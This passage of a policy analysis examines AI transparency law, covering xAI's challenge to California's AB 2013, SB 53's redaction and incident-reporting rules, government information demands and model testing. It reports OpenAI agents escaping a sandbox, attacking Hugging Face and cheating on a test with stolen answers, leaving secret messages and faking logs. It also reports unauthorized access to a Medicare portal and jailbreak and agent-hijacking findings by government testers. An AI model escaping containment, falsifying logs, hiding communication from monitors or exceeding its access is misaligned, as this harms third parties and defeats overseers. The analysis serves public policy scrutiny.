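xAI's first argument is about property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so xAI says that AB 2013 takes its property in one of two ways. Either the law simply appropriates the secrets (a "per se" taking), or it regulates them so harshly that the effect is much the same (a "regulatory" taking).

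Hattingh doubts the per se claim and knows of no company that has won one over trade secrets. AB 2013 requires general descriptions, which courts are less willing to protect than specific methods. A developer with a new way of filtering data, for example, can say that it filters its data without revealing how.

The regulatory claim is more conventional. A court weighs the economic damage to the company, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. On public purpose, Hattingh argues that training-data summaries have real uses. They could help researchers spot the risk that someone has planted harmful material in the data, or that a model saw a safety test's questions during training, which would make its score meaningless. But he concedes that disclosure to regulators might meet some of this need.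 On expectations, xAI says it had no warning, and the law does cover systems released before it existed. Hattingh replies that California has long required disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and that nobody building AI in the 2020s could safely assume that it would stay unregulated.

xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Here nearly everything depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly, and laws often fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The courts are more lenient still with some requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts.

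On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. But he also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood it needed, and that evidence might show the summaries are of little use. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals". Being more specific is awkward for a company in this position, because it must describe its secret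 in enough detail to prove that the secret exists.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where a recent case about drug prices counts against it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court rejected a takings challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their pricing. Judge Bea agreed with that part, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection. He dissented on speech, where he would have applied strict scrutiny and struck the requirement down. The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The justices were still considering the request in late June, as reported by Serebrov (2026), in *SCOTUS considers PhRMA challenge to trade secret disclosures*.

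*Stolfi* does not settle xAI's case. PhRMA challenged the Oregon law as a whole, while xAI is challenging AB 2013 as it applies to xAI, so proving one specific secret might be enough.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed skeptical of the company and cited their earlier rulings on drug-price and climate disclosure, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the court filings. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. The district court has paused the rest of the case, but developers must still publish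 their summaries.

Those summaries are vague. In its summary, OpenAI groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, partner material, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI has posted a similarly vague summary while suing over the requirement to publish one. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model, Grok, on her drawings would learn very little from it. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. That may be true of a detailed list, but a category as broad as "public internet data" would not help them decide.

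Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that if the Attorney General accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal a secret. If he demands more detail, the summaries will be more useful, but xAI's claim will be stronger.

Sokhansanj calls SB 53's redaction right a "safety valve" against takings claims, since a developer that can redact a trade secret does not lose it. Hattingh adds that courts would give more weight to preventing mass deaths than to helping customers compare chatbots. Both points seem right, but redaction is a much weaker defense against a compelled-speech claim, because the developer still has to publish the rest. If the courts accepted xAI's narrow reading of when a state can compel factual statements, SB 53, the RAISE Act and many ordinary financial, environmental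 and safety disclosure rules would also be in doubt.

### Dangerous knowledge

Trade-secret law can't settle what to do with dangerous knowledge, because the harm falls on strangers rather than on the owner of the information. The state could in principle compensate an owner for money lost when a trade secret gets out, but instructions for making a pathogen can hurt people even if the company was willing to publish them. SB 53 lists public safety and national security as separate grounds for redaction, but the clause only permits a developer to remove dangerous material and does not require it.

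Most trade secrets lose their value as rivals catch up, but dangerous information does not always become safer with time. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once users have installed the fix, so delaying publication works well. A recipe for a toxin stays dangerous for as long as people can get the ingredients, so publishing it a year late only postpones the harm.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information in model outputs if that information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It seems sensible to apply the same test when deciding what to withhold from published reports, but with some care, because a report that gathers scattered public facts and puts them in the right order may still help an attacker.

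Developers can often publish the result of a dangerous-capability test while withholding the method. Suppose that novices complete 3 of the 10 steps in making a toxin on their own, and 7 with a model's help. A government or a customer can see from these numbers that the model makes a real difference, and can act on that, without learning the toxin, the steps or anything the model said. An attacker would learn that the model is worth asking, but he would still have to get past its safeguards and do the work. Publishing the transcripts would give him the model's help without his having to get past the safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours shows how hard the safeguard was to defeat, but doesn't reveal a prompt that defeats it.

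The distinction weakens as the results get more detailed. If the developer lists which four steps the model helped with, attackers learn which expertise they can do without and which they still need to find. In cybersecurity, the result can give away most of the method. Announcing that the model found an unknown flaw in a particular program shows hackers where to look, so the program's developer needs time to fix the flaw first. If anyone can download the model's weights, there may be no safeguards to get past, and a high score shows attackers that the model is worth using.

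Withholding the method also makes the result harder to believe. Perhaps the four extra steps were trivial, or the novices were biology students. A reader can't check either possibility without details of the test, some of which the developer has good reason to hide. Better drafting can't remove this conflict, so someone other than the general public has to examine the result and the method together.

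### Whether secrecy protects anyone

Developers also withhold details of how their safeguards work, on the grounds that attackers would study them. Charnock and colleagues accept that this risk is real. Security engineers have traditionally replied that secrecy is a weak form of protection. In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A system that depends on secrecy can fail completely once someone discovers how it works, and until then its owner hears about flaws only from the people who were told how it works.

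Bommasani and colleagues say policy should increase transparency about security practices, as well as data acquisition, testing before release and effects after it. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models, which would help reveal weaknesses even if the developer does not publish them.

There is some evidence that showing safeguards to outsiders helps improve them. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government testers, given non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, bypassed them with injected instructions, coded messages and universal jailbreaks, and how the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. But the testers worked privately for governments, so this is a good argument for showing a safeguard's design to skilled outsiders and a much weaker one for publishing it online.

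Kerckhoffs's principle also applies poorly to AI. A good cipher can survive publication because its secrecy depends only on the key, which is easy to change. Nobody yet knows how to build a classifier that would stay secure after publication, and the UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to defeat one of OpenAI's. A developer can reasonably withhold the monitor's blind spot while it works on a fix. It has no comparable reason to withhold that staff read only a quarter of the flagged sessions. An intruder would gain a little from that number, but everyone else would learn a great deal from it about how seriously the company takes its own alarms.

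### Who decides what to remove

The developer makes that choice. In the invented passage, it could black out both the 5-megabyte limit and the 300 unread sessions and write "removed to protect cybersecurity" beside each. The first redaction would be honest and the second would mostly hide an embarrassment, but they would look the same to a reader. A reader who asks for a better explanation may be told that explaining further would itself be a security risk, and SB 53 allows that answer.

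Before SB 53 became law, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that developers might avoid accountability by invoking trade secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that supports California against xAI, argues that AI developers should not be able to choose which facts about their products reach the public. It was defending AB 2013, which has no redaction clause, but the objection applies at least as well to laws that have one.

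A right to redact also undermines the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described, because buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller has bad news when there are legally accepted reasons for silence. Suppose that eight of a developer's ten redactions protect real secrets and two hide failures. A reader who assumes that every redaction hides a failure is wrong about eight of them, while a reader who assumes that they all protect secrets misses both failures. Since readers can't distinguish this developer from one with ten real secrets, it isn't penalised for hiding its failures.

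Penalties could deter some unnecessary redactions, since a redaction breaks the law if it isn't necessary for a permitted purpose. But someone has to read the removed text to know that it was unnecessary, and the public can't. A court or an official might read it after a lawsuit or a leak, and some auditors now read the unredacted version and publish a statement on whether the removals matter.

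## Disclosure to government: what is reported and what officials can do with it

Unlike ordinary readers of a redacted document, government officials can order the company to hand over the missing part. Whether they get it, and whether anyone in their office can understand it, depends on their legal powers and budget. Governments receive information through four channels: reports that developers file on a schedule, reports they file after an incident, demands for documents and answers, and tests that government staff run on the models.

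In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, to others in the industry and to civil society. Hardly any law required this at the time. The laws since enacted in the EU, California, New York and Illinois mostly require confidential reports to government and leave companies to decide what they tell one another.

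### Reports on a schedule

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the agency in writing of another "reasonable schedule." Cal OES describes this requirement on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so its cybersecurity staff probably handle the filings.

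The summaries matter because they cover models that outsiders may never get to use. But a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize, and its own framework determines how much it has to assess. SB 53 doesn't list what a summary has to contain. A developer could tell Cal OES that it had studied the risk of its coding model sabotaging a training run and considered it low. An official who wanted to know how many suspicious sessions staff had read would have to ask, and the law doesn't require the developer to answer.

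The official who receives an internal-use summary also cannot easily pass it to someone better placed to judge it. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the agency and the Attorney General send incident reports and employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that clause does not mention internal-use summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes restrictions of this kind as confusing. Assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and a state emergency agency is poorly equipped to act on such information.

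New York's amended RAISE Act has a similar duty, with the summaries going to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

The European AI Office gets much more information. Under the Code of Practice, each model report must explain how the developer identified and analyzed the risks, what it did to reduce them, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. Officials therefore see the developer's reasoning as well as its conclusion, and can ask for any missing step.

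### Reports after an incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report needs only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

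Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

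Under these definitions, stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not be a reportable incident until somebody got hurt. The 24-hour rule has the same problem, because losing control of a model that is about to injure someone isn't a critical safety incident unless the model has also deceived its developer. The whistleblower part of SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition, which includes weight theft that damages property, but that definition doesn't govern what companies must report.

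Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty as large ones, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. Members of the public, presumably including victims, can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only the reports from developers.

After reviewing a report, the agency can forward it to the officials SB 53 names. From January 2027, the agency must write an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymized and aggregated information. SB 53 gives the agency no power to inspect the company, demand logs or order a fix. If a large developer fails to report, only the Attorney General can sue.

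New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but its definition of a reportable event is the same as California's, as is the one in Illinois's SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena. The shorter deadline therefore doesn't help with events that the definition excludes.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. European officials can therefore expect reports of serious breaches even when nobody was injured.

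### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

The usual view is that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face breach. Goyal, Cen and Ho say in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says only that the breach "likely" falls below the thresholds in California, Illinois and New York.

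Nobody died or was injured, so the breach couldn't qualify as a weight theft or loss of control that caused injury. No one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion either, so deception is the only remaining ground on which it could qualify.

Arnold and Llerena come closest to dissenting on this point. They call the answer "far from clear" and examine each part of the definition. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might be deception. But they might also have been using every available means to finish the task, and in July public accounts did not cover whether they had tried to hide it.

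According to Mission Local, METR reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is hard to see as anything but deceptive, since the main reason to do it is to mislead whoever is monitoring. The case for deception is therefore stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote or when Snow testified.

SB 53's exception for evaluations is narrower than many accounts suggest, because it covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company, so the exception at least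 arguably does not apply. If SB 53 excluded everything that happens during any test, developers would never have to report their models' behavior in the period when safeguards are weakest.

The last and most difficult condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of that. They also point out that nearly any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little.

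The condition concerns what an incident shows about risk, so a harmless incident can meet it. If hundreds of agents find an unknown software flaw, escape and attack a company without instructions, that seems to be fairly good evidence about the risk of autonomous cyberattacks, which SB 53 lists as one route to catastrophe. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit over the breach raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. One part of the state is telling a court that the conduct endangered the public, although another has said it didn't need a report. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the suit relies on consumer and nuisance law, which have different tests.

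On the wording alone, the breach was arguably reportable. But Cal OES's view will probably stand in practice, because no company is likely to choose a broader reading than the agency's.

In any case, the report would have needed only a few sentences. Even if OpenAI discovered the breach only on July 21, the day it announced its role, it would have had until August 5 to file. Arnold and Llerena note that the report could have left out how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach lasted before anyone noticed, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. KQED reported that, according to a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg, OpenAI did talk to law enforcement and other authorities, but the company chose what to tell them.

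State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that he thinks SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He has an interest in saying so, but some lawmakers knew about the gap in SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when the law passed.

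One reasonable argument for a high threshold is that Cal OES might miss serious incidents if it received too many reports. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, about as many as OpenAI has admitted to in testing, Cal OES would have 400 reports to read, more than one every working day. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

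Arnold and Llerena propose a lower reporting threshold for brief notices than for full reports. A company could send a brief notice of any unexpected incident that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure, and officials would ask for a full report only if the notice worried them. Minor events could go into a periodic report, partly anonymized. This seems better than the present arrangement, in which the state asks for very little information, and only after a disaster it would have heard about anyway.

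OpenAI's proposal for amending SB 53 refers to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget. A reporting duty triggered by such conduct would plainly cover Hugging Face.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Such a duty would probably also have covered an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

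The government therefore learned of the access at least ten weeks after it took place. Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew. OpenAI then took between ten and forty days to give notice, depending on when in August it found out. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it found out on August 26 or later, and it would have missed a 72-hour deadline either way.

These are only comparisons, because SB 53 would almost certainly not have applied. The access caused no known death or injury, and an agent that enters someone else's website has not necessarily deceived its developer. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to Cal OES in California, and neither OpenAI nor the agency would have had to tell Australia. Ordinary data-breach laws don't help much either. California's requires the hacked company to give notice, as KQED notes, but a company can't do that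 if it hasn't noticed the break-in.

OpenAI may have had decent reasons to wait. It was reviewing a large amount of past model activity, and a company that reports a breach too early may name the wrong victim or get other facts wrong. But the owner of a health portal needs to know quickly that someone got in, so that it can fix the vulnerability and find out what was taken, and a one-line warning would have been enough for it to start.

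The Medicare incident was one of several that emerged in the autumn. Mission Local reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Later that month OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company said it had notified the affected organizations and published its findings.

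California then cited the Australian incident in its lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is using the incident under a general consumer law, although neither its AI statute nor New York's would have required anyone to report it.

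### Demands for information

Officials who don't receive a report can request one, sometimes informally. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records from the company "to little avail".

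A subpoena is harder to ignore, though Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges, among other things, that the company didn't properly answer his. He served it as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's other cybersecurity incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

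OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will go on doing so. No court has decided who is right.

Still, the state learned of more than 80 losses of control, more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also gives OpenAI's answer to a question IAPS wanted Congress to ask, which was who noticed the breach first. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

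Bonta used his general powers as attorney general to investigate businesses, which apply to anything that looks wrong and do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. But he needs a reason to start looking, and here the victim had publicly announced the attack. A developer whose agents escaped without any victim noticing would probably not have received a subpoena.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, can similarly compel companies across the United States to produce documents and answer written questions. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike Bonta's inquiry, the FTC's covers several companies, so the agency can compare their answers to the same question. If it asked them all how many times their agents reached the internet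 without permission, for example, it could see whether OpenAI's figure is unusual or whether OpenAI merely counted more carefully.

The European Commission has the most explicit powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to send providers of general-purpose models binding requests for information under the AI Act, enforced through its AI Office. Each request includes its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information provided isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which may include access to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

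The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that means up to $600 million. SB 53 caps California's penalties at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same amount. The larger fines give a company more reason to answer difficult questions candidly.

### Letting government staff test the models

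Reports and answers to subpoenas are the developer's own account, but government testers can gather evidence themselves. The main testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

In a typical test, the developer gives the testers a model, often before release, along with information and tools that customers don't get. The testers try to make it do something dangerous, or to defeat its safeguards, and report what they find to the developer. The developer fixes what it can, and one or both sides may publish a summary.

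Access to non-public safeguards makes these tests much more informative. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests, and a separate classifier blocks 95 percent of the dangerous answers the model does give. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, the model answers 100, and 5 of those answers reach the user. A researcher using the public product sees only those 5, but a tester who can switch the classifier off sees all 100 and learns that the product would give twenty times as many dangerous answers if someone found a way around the classifier.

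OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the refusals removed, and that AISI had sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. It also said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

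This is much quicker than a lawsuit, and it helps explain why companies cooperate, since they get skilled attackers who privately report the weaknesses they find. But neither institute was set up with legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so a developer could end the arrangement if it disliked the results. That gives testers some reason to soften their public criticism, though there is no direct evidence that they have done so.

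Their findings can also go unused. CAISI's results on GPT-5.3-Codex were directly relevant to whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards, but CAISI had no authority to decide that question, and California's officials never said publicly whether they had pursued it.

Tests before release can also come too late. At Hugging Face, the models did their damage while OpenAI was still running its own evaluation. To catch such an incident, government testers would need access to models during development and to the company's training and testing systems, which is closer to an inspection than to a pre-release test.

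### Whether officials can use what they get

Government has some advantages that the public and private auditors lack. It can punish a company for lying or refusing to answer, and it can collect the same facts from every developer and compare them. It also employs people with security clearances, who can test a model on subjects such as nuclear weapons design, where a private auditor couldn't lawfully see the correct answers.

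Not every government office has all of these. Cal OES receives the reports but can't compel a company to explain them. The Attorney General can, but his office's expertise is in law. CAISI has technical staff and access to cleared experts but can't punish anyone. The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining the three, but it has had its enforcement powers only since August.

Comparison also requires companies to report similar things in a similar form. SB 53 lets each developer decide what to assess and how to summarize it. If one company reports "low" risk from internal use and another reports "moderate", an official can't tell whether the second company's models are more dangerous or its staff reported more honestly. Officials would need common definitions, but the Legislature didn't give Cal OES a general power to write them. Its only rulemaking power over incident reports is to designate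 federal standards that a developer can follow instead. New York's office has more freedom to add requirements, which may be one of the most useful differences between the two laws.

California has started to hire technical staff who could read the reports. In late 2025 Bonta planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state is competing for a small number of people with companies that can pay them far more. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors has since gone to work at Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic,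 and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

The lack of staff also makes it hard to know whether the law is working. At the August hearing, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. An empty incident file could mean that nothing serious has happened, that the trigger is too narrow, or that a company has broken the law. Cal OES can't tell which from its own records, and neither can the Attorney General without outside evidence.

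Voluntary disclosure may also put companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that developers who offer information will face more scrutiny than those who don't. California's use of OpenAI's own publications as evidence fits this pattern, though the state can reply that it sued over the conduct and that OpenAI withheld more than it disclosed. Still, a rival with a similar record and no publications has not been sued so far. A broader reporting duty would reduce this unfairness because companies that don't volunteer information would also have to report.

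### When the government changes its mind

Officials can also lose these powers. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require AI developers to report their largest training runs, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

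The government testers have changed direction too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both still test models for severe risks, but they depend on government priorities and companies' goodwill, either of which could change.

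Statutes are harder to undo, though SB 53 has opponents in Washington. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. Wiener called it "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do the same (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency that buys AI could conceivably weaken the state's rules for its suppliers.

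Political change can also expand disclosure. Since the summer's incidents, Newsom has ordered faster oversight of AI and signed two more bills on safeguards, according to CBS News. Wiener predicted in February that mandatory outside audits, which were in SB 1047 but not in SB 53, could return under California's next governor.

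## How governments protect secrets, and the risks of state secrecy

When a company gives a trade secret to a public authority, rivals and journalists can file public-records requests for it, officials can publish it, and hackers can steal it. The law protects companies fairly well against records requests and publication. But a government can also use secrecy rules to hide its own decisions. In 2026 the White House invoked them to withhold its framework for reviewing AI models.

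### Exemptions from public-records laws

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information that came from outside the government. For decades, courts mostly treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause its owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

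The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. A trial court ordered the department to release the figures because it did not expect their release to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three, holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

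Suppose a developer gives government testers a list of prompts that defeat one of its safeguards, under a confidentiality agreement, and then fixes the safeguard. Under the old test, a journalist requesting the list could have argued that rivals would gain little from attacks that no longer work. Now the government may be able to withhold the list because the company keeps such lists private and the testers promised to do the same. The journalist still has a weaker argument for release, because a 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they refuse most requests.

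Officials have personal reasons to be cautious too. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year, while withholding too much carries no prison term. A company that hears of a planned release can also sue to stop it.

California protects companies' reports more directly. Under SB 53, the state's Public Records Act doesn't cover developers' incident reports, their summaries of risks from internal use, or employees' reports of danger. Cal OES doesn't have to show that releasing them would harm anyone, and the exemption has no end date. Californians can read the agency's annual totals but have no right to see the report on a particular incident.

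In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. A separate EU regulation on access to documents lets an overriding public interest outweigh a company's commercial interests. Exemption 4 has no such balancing test, so an American journalist can't get the information simply by showing that the public badly needs it.

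### If the government publishes a secret

A legislature could still order an agency to publish information that companies have given it. The Supreme Court considered this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which xAI relies on in its challenge to California's training-data law. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data so that it could sell pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when judging rivals' applications.

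The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972, no law promised to keep it secret, so Monsanto could not reasonably have relied on secrecy. From then until the end of September 1978, the law promised to protect trade secrets, and the Court held that breaking this promise could be a taking of property. After that, Monsanto knew the new rules and could choose whether to submit data under them. Even for the middle period, the Court said Monsanto should seek compensation and did not let it block disclosure in advance.

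The same reasoning would probably apply if California repealed SB 53's exemption. Developers might have a claim over reports they filed while the exemption was in force, though an exemption from records requests is a weaker promise than the one Monsanto received. They would have little basis for a claim over reports filed after the repeal. A government that wants to publish information eventually should therefore say so before collecting it.

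### Classification and nuclear tests

Public-records exemptions let an agency refuse requests for a company's secrets, while classification restricts who may see information whose release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification: confidential, secret and top secret. The level depends on whether disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. To read classified material, a person must generally hold a security clearance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and need to know the information for their work.

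The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders have as much trouble checking whether officials follow this rule as they do checking a developer's redactions.

Information about nuclear weapons is subject to stricter rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government declassifies it. A private tester who obtained a correct warhead design from an AI model might therefore have classified information on an unapproved laptop.

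Anthropic tests its models for nuclear risk with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The company has said that it put a version of its Claude model in a top-secret computing environment where NNSA staff could test it. NNSA experts could compare the model's answers with classified knowledge and judge whether it would help someone build a weapon. To protect that knowledge, the agency gave Anthropic only general guidance and high-level metrics, so Anthropic did not see everything the tests showed about its own model.

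Anthropic and NNSA also built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that Anthropic staff without security clearances could read, and Anthropic used it to develop the classifier. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier was right about 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. On artificial conversations, it caught about 95 percent of those about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic was already running it on real conversations with Claude.

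Neither partner published the results of the tests on how much Claude could help a weapon builder. The public learned that the tests existed and that one safeguard worked fairly well on conversations its makers had written. The secrecy is easy to justify, since the full results could show a weapon builder which questions are worth asking. But outsiders have to trust two parties that want the partnership to look successful.

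### The break-in at a chemical-security database

A government office that collects companies' secrets becomes a target. Between January 23 and 26, 2024, hackers broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants had used it to tell the government what dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. The hackers got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, a software company. Four days before the break-in, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices against known flaws.

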